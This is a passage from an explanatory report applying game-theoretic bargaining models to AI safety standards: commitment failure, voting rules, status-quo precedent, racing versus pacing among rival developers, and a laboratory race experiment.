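- There is a 25% chance that the other two commitments also hold. The demands then clash, and A loses 3.3.
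- There is a 75% chance that at least one of the others fails. A then gains 3.3, unless A is the proposer and would have had the extra anyway. That leaves a 50% chance of gaining.

A gains more often than it loses, so it asks for more, and the moderate agreement breaks down. If ρ were 0.8, A would lose 64% of the time and gain only 24% of the time, so it would keep asking for a third. With three parties, A asks for more when ρ is below √(2/5), or about 0.63.

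Below this line, every equilibrium involves some risk of delay. The loss is small when commitments almost never hold. With ρ = 0.1, even the tough demands lead to agreement in 97% of rounds. With ρ = 0.9, the parties can agree at once on equal shares, but the tough equilibrium still exists, with a deal in fewer than 3% of rounds. More reliable commitments therefore make both a better and a much worse outcome possible, depending on what the parties expect of each other.

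### Larger groups

Parties in a larger group are more tempted to ask for more, because somebody else's commitment is more likely to fail and leave something to capture. Miettinen and Vanberg showed that, for n parties, an equilibrium without delay exists only if ρ is at least ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)). In the toughest equilibrium, a deal requires all commitments but one to fail, which is very unlikely in a large group.

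| Parties | Lowest ρ that allows agreement without delay | Chance of a deal per round in the toughest equilibrium, if ρ = 0.5 | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 85% | 11% | 9 |
| 16 | 95% | 0.03% | about 3,900 |

The last two rows match the White House accord and the original Seoul group in size. Nobody expects 16 companies to meet 3,900 times, and they could settle on a milder equilibrium in which fewer commitments have to fail. But Miettinen and Vanberg's earlier draft, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), proves that even the shortest equilibrium delay grows with the number of parties, in a model that frees the proposer from its own commitment. A group can also avoid long delays by leaving little to divide. Each Seoul company set its own thresholds, so none needed a concession from the other 15.

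Miettinen and Vanberg take their examples from international organisations. In 2002 the World Trade Organization missed a deadline on intellectual property rules because one member blocked consensus. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, observers interpreted the Turkish president's public objections as an attempt to extract concessions. Miettinen and Vanberg also note that after the WTO and the EU admitted new members, the WTO's Doha talks failed and EU decisions in sensitive areas stalled. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, since larger groups also have more varied interests.

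### Why one spare vote is enough

Now suppose that any two of the three developers can adopt a standard, and that each commits to accepting no less than 35 units. If A proposes, it needs only one partner and leaves the other with nothing. B can ensure that A chooses it by asking for 34, C can respond by asking for 33, and so on. The undercutting stops at 30, the value of another round to each developer. A commitment to accept no less than 30 has no effect, because each developer would refuse less anyway.

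The parties therefore agree in the first round. The proposer takes 70, its partner gets 30 and the third developer gets nothing. Before they know who will propose, each developer expects 33.3, so on average nobody loses from the rule change.

Miettinen and Vanberg proved that there is no delay under any voting rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one of the parties to agree. One spare vote is enough because no party wants to be the one left out. With six developers and a five-vote rule, the proposer keeps 40, four partners get 15 each and one developer gets nothing. Lowering the requirement from six votes to five removes the delay entirely, so lowering it again to four only lets the proposer leave out a second developer.

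In their 2023 draft, Miettinen and Vanberg suggest an all-but-one rule as a compromise for the EU. Many member states resist the qualified majority rule, under which several countries can be outvoted at once. A rule that lets the others override only one country might worry them less, and in the model it would prevent delay just as well.

### Review dates, expiry clauses and voting rules

These models suggest that a fixed expiry date is better for two parties than commitments that lapse at random. When commitments fail at random after a year on average, the parties split the gain about 48–52 after a six-month delay. When commitments expire after each yearly round, the parties split it about 47–53 without delay. Expiry is not the only difference between the models, since Miettinen and Perea also fix who proposes. A standards agreement could copy both features by stating when each party's commitments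 end and who will draft the next version.

How often to hold reviews is less clear. If commitments fail at a steady rate, more of them survive from one meeting to the next when meetings are frequent. Parties also lose less by rejecting a greedy demand, because their next chance to agree comes sooner. Suppose each commitment has a 50% chance of surviving a year. Its chance of surviving half a year is then 71%, which is enough for three parties to agree without delay. Its chance of surviving three months is 84%, just short of what six parties need. Sixteen parties would need to meet slightly more often than once a month.

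But frequent reviews can also prolong a deadlock. If the three developers are already in the toughest equilibrium, they need at least two commitments to fail in the same round, which seldom happens when rounds are short. They would wait nearly four years on average for this if they met every quarter, compared with about two years if they met annually. Miettinen and Vanberg's analysis of frequent meetings also assumes that parties can rebuild their commitments however soon the next round comes, but a chief executive who backed down in March would probably find it hard to make a convincing commitment again in April.

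An expiry clause has to settle what applies after the expiry date if the parties haven't agreed on new terms. In the one-round version of Miettinen and Perea's model, the proposer gets δ times its fallback share and the responder gets the rest. Suppose last year's standard gave A 60 units and B 40, and it is A's turn to propose:

- If the old terms remain in force until the parties replace them, A gets 54 and B gets 46.
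- If the standard simply ends and nothing replaces it, A's fallback is worth nothing, and B can commit to all 100.

Keeping the old terms as the status quo therefore prevents a large swing against whoever is drafting. The experiment in Jena suggests that real responders would demand less than theory predicts, but even a moderate swing could discourage a company or government from offering to write the next draft. The drawback is that a weak standard would stay in force until the parties improved it.

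The proposer may also have an alternative outside the talks. Miettinen and Perea explain that if this alternative is better than waiting for the next round, the responder must leave the proposer at least as much as the alternative is worth. If a regulator drafting the standard could get a result worth 60 by legislating, companies can hold out for no more than 40. If legislation would be worth only 20 to the regulator, it does not affect the split.

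A body of companies that writes common tests would also have to choose a voting rule. If the six signatories of the White House accord required unanimity at their meetings on standards, any of them could hold up a test method by committing to an extreme position. If five votes were enough, a company that did this would risk being left out. This is a good argument for an all-but-one rule, as long as the losing company accepts the result.

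### Do the assumptions hold for safety standards?

A company that loses a vote on a voluntary standard can leave, but an outvoted party in Miettinen and Vanberg's model cannot, and it gets nothing. Suppose the sixth developer's departure would reduce the standard's value to the other five from 100 to 70. The five would concede as much as 30 to keep that developer in, and it could commit to demanding nearly that much under any voting rule. If the standard were worthless without the sixth developer, that developer would have a veto in practice.

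Voluntary pledges fall between unanimity and majority rule. Microsoft couldn't block the White House accord by declining to sign, but the six signatories couldn't bind Microsoft either. The result for majority rule applies better to governments that vote on a law, because the law then covers every developer in the market. Losing a minor developer may not matter to a pledge, but a pledge loses much of its purpose if it doesn't cover the developer with the most dangerous model.

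In the models, the gain is also fixed, so a quick agreement is always better than a slow one. This is doubtful for safety standards, because developers might adopt a poor test in March when a much better one would have been ready in June. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that other economists have found that majority rule can lead to premature agreements when waiting can increase the total. Unanimity does better in that case, because a proposer who needs only a majority may prefer sharing a smaller gain with a few others now to sharing a larger one with everyone later.

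Losing a vote can also harm a party in ways the model leaves out. In their 1960s work on voting rules, the economists Buchanan and Tullock weighed the difficulty of reaching a decision against the harm the decision does to those who opposed it. Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately model only the difficulty of reaching a decision. An all-but-one rule can override the most cautious developer as easily as the most reckless one, and the people who would suffer from an unsafe AI model have no vote under any of these rules.

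The assumption that everyone can see which commitments still hold is also hard to defend. A board may privately tell its negotiators that they can give way, and rivals may not find out for months. The proposer then has to guess how much each party will accept, and may offer too little. In two-party models where one side doesn't know how stubborn the other is, delay can occur because a party finds out by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg explain that such models quickly become too complicated to solve with many parties, because everyone has to keep track of beliefs about everyone else. Publishing the exact terms and end date of each commitment would bring a real negotiation closer to models that assume visible commitments, although it wouldn't reveal private instructions.

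Commitments may also fail together. For example, a serious AI accident could undo every developer's argument against outside testing in the same week. Party A gains from asking for more than a third only if its own commitment holds while someone else's fails. If all commitments held or failed together, A could never gain this way, and moderate demands would be safe at any ρ. This resembles Dutta's result for two parties with the same revoking cost. Governments with separate electorates are closer to the case where commitments fail independently.

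Like Dutta's newer model, these three all stop at the first agreement, but part of the value of this year's AI standard is its effect on next year's status quo. The examples with expiry clauses treat each year as a separate bargain, which leaves out that effect and any precedent carried from one round to the next. A party that knew it would face the same rivals every year might accept less now to start from a better position later, or refuse a good offer because of the terms it would set for future rounds.

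## Can repeated costly commitments settle on a fair shared standard?

In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025), two parties keep bargaining after they reach an agreement. They divide a new gain in every period, without end, and each division they agree on becomes the starting point for the next. Pei (2026) instead lists a working paper called *Commitment and Agreement in Repeated Bargaining*, which may be a revised version. The model is not about AI, but it is closer than the others to the case of two developers who meet every year to divide the work of a testing standard.

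Each period has the same steps:

1. A and B choose at the same moment. Each either stays flexible or pays a cost, c, to commit to a take-it-or-leave-it demand.
2. If only one commits, it gets its demand and the flexible party gets the rest. If both commit, they get what they asked for when the demands are compatible. Otherwise they clash, and that period's gain is lost.
3. If both stay flexible, they divide the gain according to the status quo, which is the division from the last period without a clash.

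Commitments last one period, so a party that wants the same protection next year has to pay c again. The status quo gives no protection by itself. If last year's split was 50–50 and A now commits to taking everything, B gets nothing this year if it is flexible, and next year starts from 100–0. If B has also committed, there is no standard this year, but next year still starts from 50–50.

The worked numbers below assume that a share x of the gain is worth √x to the party that gets it. The whole gain is then worth 1 and half is worth 0.707, so each party prefers a certain half to a coin toss for everything. The commitment cost is 0.01 on the same scale, about the value a party with 50 units would lose by giving up 1.4 of them. The discount factor is δ = 0.99, and all values are averages per period.

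### If today's terms don't shape tomorrow's

Suppose first that a ministry sets the default terms each year without regard to what A and B agreed the year before. Pei shows in Proposition 1 that nobody then commits to a moderate demand in any Markov perfect equilibrium.

Nothing A does this year affects next year, so A considers only this year's gain. If the default gives A 60 units, A has no reason to make a costly commitment to 60 or less. When B is flexible too, A gets 60 without committing. When B has committed, a flexible A gets whatever B leaves, which is at least as much as A could have secured with a compatible demand. A therefore commits only to demands above 60, and B likewise commits only to demands above 40. If both commit, their demands add up to more than 100 and clash. A commitment can therefore succeed only against a flexible rival, and a flexible rival accepts anything, so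 a party that commits may as well demand all 100.

With an equal default and the numbers above, each party in the symmetric equilibrium demands everything 96.6% of the time. They clash in 93% of years, and each gets an average value of 0.024. In other equilibria, one party always demands everything and the other always gives way. These avoid clashes, but the two parties' values add up to only 0.99, compared with 1.414 if they shared equally at no cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen found the same pattern in a single negotiation, and repeating the negotiation doesn't help if each year is a separate contest.

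### If today's terms become tomorrow's status quo

Pei's Theorem 1 covers the game in which the last successful division carries over. If the parties are patient and commitment costs are low, there are Markov perfect equilibria in which both commit to an equal split in almost every period. Their payoffs are close to those from a permanent equal split with no commitment costs.

The table shows what A gets when the current status quo is 50–50.

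| A's choice | B stays flexible | B commits to half | B commits to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50, and equal terms continue | 50, and equal terms continue | 0, and next year starts from 0–100 |
| Commit to half | 50, and equal terms continue | 50, and equal terms continue | Clash, but equal terms continue |
| Commit to everything | 100, and next year starts from 100–0 | Clash, but equal terms continue | Clash, but equal terms continue |

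In equilibrium, each party mixes all three actions, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between them. If A always committed to half, B would save c by staying flexible, as in a single negotiation, and that would invite A to demand everything. But if A were likely to demand everything, B would want to commit to half again, because a clash would lose B only one year's gain, while giving way would lose it the equal status quo as well. The parties don't have to choose at random, as long as neither can predict what the other's board will decide that year.

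The probabilities depend on how much the status quo is worth. In Pei's equilibrium, a party that starts from 100–0 commits to demanding everything again in nearly every period, and the other party hardly ever challenges it, because a challenge costs c and almost always fails. The first party's average value is 0.990 and the second's is zero. Under equal terms, each party's average value is 0.697.

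Committing to half instead of staying flexible reduces B's payoff by 0.01 and otherwise matters only if A demands everything. In that case, it preserves all of B's future gains under equal terms, which are worth 0.697 a year from next year on, or 69 in total after discounting. Because these gains are so large relative to 0.01, B is indifferent between the two options when the chance that A will demand everything is only 0.01/69, or about 0.014%.

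A compares demanding everything with demanding half. If B is flexible, A gains 0.293 this year and about as much in every later year, for a total of 29.3. If B has committed to half, A loses 0.707 in the clash. A is therefore indifferent between the two demands when B commits to half about 41 times as often as it stays flexible.

In the equilibrium that these conditions give, each party commits to half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible about 2.4% of the time and demands everything about 0.014% of the time. The parties clash roughly once in 3,500 rounds. Each party's value is 0.697, compared with a best possible 0.707. The loss is roughly the commitment cost, which the parties bear in most rounds although they almost never need the protection. In the two-developer example, this is like each developer getting 48.6 units every year for certain instead of 50.

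Risk aversion doesn't drive the result. If 50 units were worth exactly half as much as 100, the same equations would have each party commit to half about 99% of the time. Patience matters more:

| Discount factor | Commits to half | Stays flexible | Demands everything | Average value | Average time before one party takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.014% | 0.697 | 146,000 rounds |
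| 0.9 | 80.4% | 19.4% | 0.16% | 0.696 | 1,600 rounds |
| 0.5 | 44.7% | 53.9% | 1.5% | 0.687 | 64 rounds |

An impatient party skips its renewals more often because it cares less about the terms it will inherit. Its average value hardly falls, but the equal terms are much less secure. A developer that expects the next generation of models to decide the market would be near the bottom of the table.

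When parties use commitments to defend a fair precedent, they also benefit from a lower commitment cost, because renewing the commitments costs them less. Raising c from 0.01 to 0.05 (with δ = 0.99) lowers each party's value from 0.697 to 0.657. In a single negotiation, a lower commitment cost had the opposite effect, leading to more deadlock.

### Why the parties wouldn't tear it up

Game theorists have long known that patient parties can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. A and B could agree that if either demanded more than half, they would have no standard for ten years. But once A had broken the rule, both would be better off skipping the punishment and starting again. If both foresee this, the threat may not deter either of them.

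An arrangement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly want to replace it, even after someone has misbehaved. Pei's equilibrium comes close to meeting this test. Suppose B was flexible in the wrong year and A took everything. The parties keep cooperating, and A keeps taking everything. B would like to return to equal shares, but A would lose by agreeing, so they have nothing to renegotiate. B therefore has good reason to fear being caught without a commitment.

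The equilibrium is only nearly renegotiation-proof because the parties still waste a little. Under equal terms, both would be better off by about 0.01 a year if they could agree to stop making costly commitments and split the gain. This waste disappears as commitment costs approach zero and the discount factor approaches 1. Some earlier models of legislatures also produced moderate demands, but they relied on the parties behaving wastefully under certain status quos, and the parties would have wanted to renegotiate that behaviour.

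Renegotiation-proofness may be too strict a test for international talks, since it assumes that parties will find any change that benefits them all. The economists Miller and Watson model repeated games in which talks can fail. The parties negotiate at the start of each period over how to behave from then on. If they agree, they divide the gain over disagreement according to fixed bargaining weights. If they disagree, they may behave in a way that is bad for both. Governments that have just walked out of a summit could be stuck in such behavior for some time, so the threat of a jointly harmful punishment can sometimes be credible.

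### Will the parties reach the fair equilibrium?

A fair equilibrium exists by Theorem 1, but A and B won't necessarily reach it. The equations behind the 97.6% figure have a second solution, in which each party demands everything 98.6% of the time under equal terms and its average value is 0.0001. If both expect constant clashes, an equal status quo is worth almost nothing, so neither has much reason to defend it. The two solutions have the same costs, patience and rules, and differ only in what the parties expect of each other.

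The effect of an unequal precedent also depends on what the parties expect. In the version of the equilibrium that starts from 50–50, if the status quo became even 51–49, the party with 51 would demand everything in the next round and the other would stay flexible. But Pei also constructs equilibria in which the parties move to equal shares from any starting division that gives both of them something. With a starting point of 60–40 and the same numbers as before, they move to 50–50 in the first round 99.9% of the time, and each has an average value of about 0.697. The party with 60 gives up little by committing to half, because it would collect its 60 only if both parties were flexible, which they seldom are.

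In the model, a developer that accepted 40 last year might soon recover, or might soon lose the rest. It can't tell which from the 40 alone. It would need some idea of how its rival interprets the concession.

Laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect people to settle near equality. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports experiments at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, in which one member of a group proposes a division. First proposers got far less than standard theory predicts. In one type of game, their share fell further when more rounds were possible, which the theory also did not predict. The experiments showed no sign that knowing in advance who would propose later strengthened the first proposer, although it should have.

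The students in the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen also favoured an equal split when they could commit to a demand. Neither experiment tested Pei's game, in which terms carry over and each renewal costs something, but the results suggest that people easily come to expect an equal division, which would help A and B reach the good equilibrium. It is less clear how far this applies to companies with billions of dollars at stake, or what they would regard as equal. Pei's parties are identical, but a developer with a tenth of its rival's staff is unlikely to accept half of the testing as its fair share.

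### Precedent in larger groups

Precedent can work against fairness when there are more than two parties. Economists have studied this mainly in legislatures, where a law stays in force until the members replace it. In *Dynamic Coalitions*, Baron and Bowen (2013) analysed a legislature that divides a dollar in every period by voting between a new proposal and the previous period's division. They found Markov perfect equilibria in which the same winning coalition keeps supporting the same policy, for the whole game in their basic model. A shared standard could similarly be stable even if some parties never supported it.

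Giving one party a veto makes the others worse off. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, showed that the veto player's share eventually gets arbitrarily close to the whole, regardless of the starting division or how patient the members are. Laboratory experiments supported the main predictions.

An example shows how precedent helps the veto player. Suppose A has a veto, and a proposal needs A's vote and one other. The status quo is 40 for A and 30 each for B and C, and the members consider only the current round. A offers B 31, keeps 69 and leaves C with nothing. This division becomes the status quo for the next round, so A can win C's vote by offering 1 and keep 99. B, which helped pass the first proposal, loses its 31. A patient B would anticipate this and demand more for its vote, which fits Nunnari's finding that patience slows the process but doesn't stop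 it. He also found that the veto player supports some reforms that reduce its own share, presumably because they let it win another member's vote later with a small offer.

With two parties, each effectively has a veto, since either can cause a clash. This is part of why equal terms can survive in Pei's model. In a group that decides by majority, the only party with a veto may be a developer that the standard can't do without. Terms could then shift in that developer's favour from one review to the next, even if each change looked minor. Requiring unanimity would give everyone a veto, but it would also bring back the delays that Miettinen and Vanberg found in groups of three or more.

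Pei's parties also argue only about shares. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys models with an inherited status quo and distinguishes dividing a sum from choosing a policy on a scale. Deciding which developer builds which tests is a division of a sum, but developers also have to decide how much risk should trigger a delay. That is a choice on a scale, and it may have no equivalent of an equal split.

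### When does a safety concession become a precedent?

Pei assumes that the last successful division automatically becomes the status quo. In negotiations over AI standards, whether the last agreement becomes the status quo depends on how the parties write it and on what happens between rounds.

Suppose A agrees this year to let outside evaluators test its models for a month before release. This becomes a precedent in Pei's sense only if next year's talks start from that month of testing, so that A would have to do something costly to shorten it. This is likely when the agreement's text carries old terms forward. The EU code fits fairly well, because each yearly reassessment starts from the company's existing framework. Summits where the host drafts a new declaration each time fit less well, unless the participants treat earlier promises as still binding, as OpenAI did when it restated its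 Bletchley and Seoul promises before the Paris summit.

Negotiators sometimes offer a concession "without prejudice", meaning that nobody may cite it later. This makes a single concession easier to give. But if every concession were made this way, the developers would be in the situation of Proposition 1, where nobody has a reason to commit to a moderate demand. A government would have the same effect if it imposed new default terms every year regardless of what the developers last agreed. Pei's results are therefore a reason for a regulator to take the developers' latest agreement as its default, provided that the agreement is worth keeping.

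Technical change can also make a precedent hard to apply. If A spent 50 units on testing last year and the tests no longer distinguish between models, it isn't clear what an equal contribution would be this year. A could offer to run the old tests again and claim to be respecting the precedent, while B insists that an equal share now means building new ones. They would then have to bargain over what the status quo is, a problem that never arises in the model.

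Each party also has to know how the work was actually divided in the last round. In Pei's model, both parties observe everything. If A promised to carry 50 units of the work but quietly carried 30, B might keep defending an equal split as the precedent when it no longer was. Outside audits would help, even without the power to penalize anyone, because both developers would then know the actual division from which the next round starts.

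A concession in one negotiation can affect others. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models a central party that has a public dispute with each of two opponents. Each party may be stubborn, meaning it never concedes, and the others can't tell at first. If the central party concedes in one dispute while both are unresolved, the concession reveals that it isn't stubborn, and both disputes end at once. If nobody has conceded by a certain date, everyone concludes that nobody ever will.

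A developer that has refused outside evaluators in both the EU and California is in a similar position. If it gives way to the EU, California learns that the developer's refusal was never absolute. Precedent matters here because it reveals information, whereas the parties in Pei's model already know everything about each other and care about precedent because it sets their starting point. California could still draw conclusions from the EU agreement even if a without-prejudice clause stopped it from citing that agreement. The developer might keep the two negotiations separate by pointing to a real difference between them, such as a law that requires evaluators in only one place.

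In Pei's model, an equal division of the work would be a success even under a weak standard, because the model includes only the gain the developers share and not the risk of an accident that would harm them both.

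## When will rival developers hold to a threshold without an enforcer?

If a disaster would ruin both developers, each has a selfish reason to be careful even when nobody can punish carelessness. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when this reason is strong enough to make two profit-maximizing AI companies slow down. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of AI capabilities until safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon publicly supported the call.

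In the model, each developer chooses how fast to develop, sees what the other is doing and can change its speed at any time. Neither makes promises, pays commitment costs or faces fines.

### Racing and pacing

A developer's speed is a number between 0 and 1. At full speed, the developer adds one unit of capability a year. The level of capability the world can handle safely also rises, at a fixed speed g below full speed. Fudenberg and Koh call this level the safety threshold. Unlike the thresholds in company policies, it rises on its own and nobody sets it, so "safe level" is a less confusing name.

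A disaster can happen only while the leader is above the safe level, and it would permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard is the yearly rate at which disaster happens. A constant hazard of 0.05 means a 5% chance of disaster within a year and a 39% chance within ten. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the safe level, so a developer in second place can't reduce it by stopping. If the leader pauses, the danger lasts until the safe level catches up with the capability of the models it has already built.

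Racing means that both developers always go at full speed. Pacing means that they move along with the safe level at speed g. The full pacing strategy also covers what a developer does when the two are apart or have overshot:

- A developer that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up.
- A developer that is ahead does whatever pays best against a rival that is catching up. It may pause at once, race a little further and then pause, or never pause.
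- Two tied developers race up to the safe level and then pace. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race.

### When pacing pays more than racing

Each unit of capability that a developer adds raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit that its rival adds lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs them (1 − g)(α − β) in yearly growth, but it spares them the hazard. A hazard reduces the value of future profits just as slower growth does, so joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

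effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The actual hazard may rise as the leader gets further ahead of the safe level. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

Suppose that g = 0.5, α − β = 0.04 and the hazard is a constant λ above the safe level. The developers discount future profits at a yearly rate r of 0.1, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9 between one year and the next. In multiples of a developer's current yearly profit:

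- Joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.08 = 12.5.
- Joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.06 + λ).

The two are equal when λ is 0.02. At 0.05, racing is worth only about 9.1.

Racing at the break-even hazard is still unsafe for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.02, racing carries an 18% chance of disaster within ten years, and at any lower hazard the developers earn more by racing. The faster the market grows, the more danger they will accept. If racing together raised their profits by 50% a year instead of 4%, and r were 0.6, the break-even hazard would be 0.25, or a 22% chance of disaster every year. They accept this much risk because, in the model, they count a disaster only as lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about the losses to society.

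Safety research lowers the break-even hazard because it lets pacing developers move faster. If g were 0.8, pacing would be worthwhile at a hazard of 0.008 or higher.

### Three ranges of hazard

The break-even hazard compares what developers get when both pace with what they get when both race, but it doesn't show what each will do when it can't control the other. To work that out, Fudenberg and Koh looked for Markov perfect equilibria and found two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 0.12 and β = 0.08, these are 0.02 and 0.06.

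| Hazard | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 0.02 | 18% | 12.5 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 39% | 9.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.07 | 50% | 7.7 | 12.5 | Only pacing |

Below the lower cut-off, racing is worth more than pacing, so neither developer will pace forever. A developer that starts level with its rival can always secure at least the value of racing by going at full speed, since the rival can't go any faster.

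Above the lower cut-off, pacing is stable because a lead is hard to keep. If A speeds up, B sees it at once and goes at full speed too. A's lead stays tiny, and if A keeps going, it ends up with roughly the value of racing, which is now lower.

But racing is also stable up to the higher cut-off. When both developers slow down, each loses growth from its own capability but gains from its rival's restraint. If A slows down alone, it gives up (1 − g)α, or 0.06, to avoid a hazard of 0.05 and gets nothing back from B, so it races. When the hazard is above 0.06, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

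In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a developer with a slight lead in the middle range tries pacing until its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing, so the leader goes back to racing and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to deter a company that expects no response from its rival.

The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it grows with how much each developer's progress damages the other's profits. If α were 0.05 and β were 0.01, racing and pacing would both be possible only at hazards between 0.02 and 0.025. Expectations about the other developer therefore matter most between close rivals. In the middle range, even a public statement with no penalty for breaking it could help, because both developers prefer pacing and each needs only a reason to believe the other will pace. The same statement would achieve nothing at a hazard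 below 0.02.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, two chief executives described preferences that fit the middle range. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do, because such things are easy to say when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

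Developers can also start holding to the threshold too late. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 and both developers are already above the safe level. While they wait for the safe level to catch up, their profits don't grow and the danger continues. In the example, waiting is worth more than racing only if they are less than 2.9 units above the safe level, a gap that would take almost six years to close. Beyond that point they race, although both would have been better off never leaving the safe level.

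Patience also favours pacing, but only if the hazard rises with distance, because a patient developer gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. If the hazard is constant, neither cut-off depends on r.

### Can threats of a future race do better?

Markov strategies ignore past behaviour. If developers can respond to it, they can agree to pace until either one stops, and then to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh proved that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this agreement can sustain permanent pacing exactly when permanent pacing is worth at least as much as racing. In the example, the threshold is again a hazard of 0.02, so the threat of an endless race doesn't extend pacing to lower risks. The threat also isn't renegotiation-proof, since both developers would rather go back to pacing than carry it out. The pacing strategy described earlier doesn't have this weakness,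 because it lets the developers resume pacing once the one that fell behind has caught up.

If the hazard is low and the developers discount the future heavily enough, responding to the past doesn't help, because every equilibrium from a tied start at the safe level is an endless race. Some forms of cooperation also increase the danger. When r plus the hazard is below α, there can be an equilibrium in which the developers take turns moving ahead at some risk, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

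Fudenberg and Koh also derived an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. A developer can pause and leave its rival in front. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, so its caution also protects the developer that paused. Each developer can therefore guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing. If a disaster were too likely by a certain date, the developers' average profits would fall below that minimum, which can't happen in equilibrium. The limit holds only if r is greater than α and g is greater than 0.5, which excludes the example above. Even then, it may allow a good deal of risk.

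### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Pacing relies on each developer noticing quickly when the other speeds up. But developers build and test AI systems internally before releasing them. In another version of the model, a new capability stays hidden for L years, during which it neither earns profits nor creates danger. A developer that is supposed to be pacing can therefore race in secret. When its rival finds out, the cheating developer is L(1 − g) units ahead, and it keeps that lead because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

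Fudenberg and Koh define L* as the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium. With the same numbers as before, their formula gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | None |
| 0.021 | 4 months |
| 0.025 | 1.6 years |
| 0.03 | 3.4 years |
| 0.05 | 15 years |
| 0.06 or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just high enough for pacing. These lags are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If r, α, β and the hazard were all ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, so 3.4 years would become four months. A developer could easily keep a model in-house for that long. The assumption that hidden models are harmless is also doubtful, since a company's staff and systems may use a model heavily before outsiders know about it.

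Developers can therefore gain by letting others see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that tracks a company's internal research. Admitting an evaluator is a commitment because the developer can still speed up, but not secretly. The evaluator needs no power to punish, because the rival's response punishes any speed-up. But full openness doesn't guarantee pacing, since in the middle range both developers may race openly.

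Faster news can even do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops can't start again, and the danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. Each developer also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how much they trust each other:

- With little trust, they race until disaster strikes.
- With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes.
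- With high trust, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever.

When developers trust each other moderately, better monitoring can at first make them less likely to stop early. If developer A will soon find out whether developer B has stopped, A loses little by waiting for confirmation, and B can reason the same way. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough for a developer that stops to count on a prompt response from the other. Weekly evaluator reports might therefore be more useful than quarterly ones by a larger margin than the difference in delay suggests.

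### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that paired people recruited online as rival technology companies in a simplified race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points per round, whatever the other player did. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

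The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

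The second and third columns show a player's expected points over a race of average length, which is nine rounds. The last column shows what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time even when mutual recklessness would have made them lose nearly everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People were somewhat less careful in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. A separate test of each player's willingness to gamble didn't predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

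The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind, which the paper is named after, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often if both had just played Safe, but the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the regression left out players' first moves. All these findings come from exploratory analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as causal.

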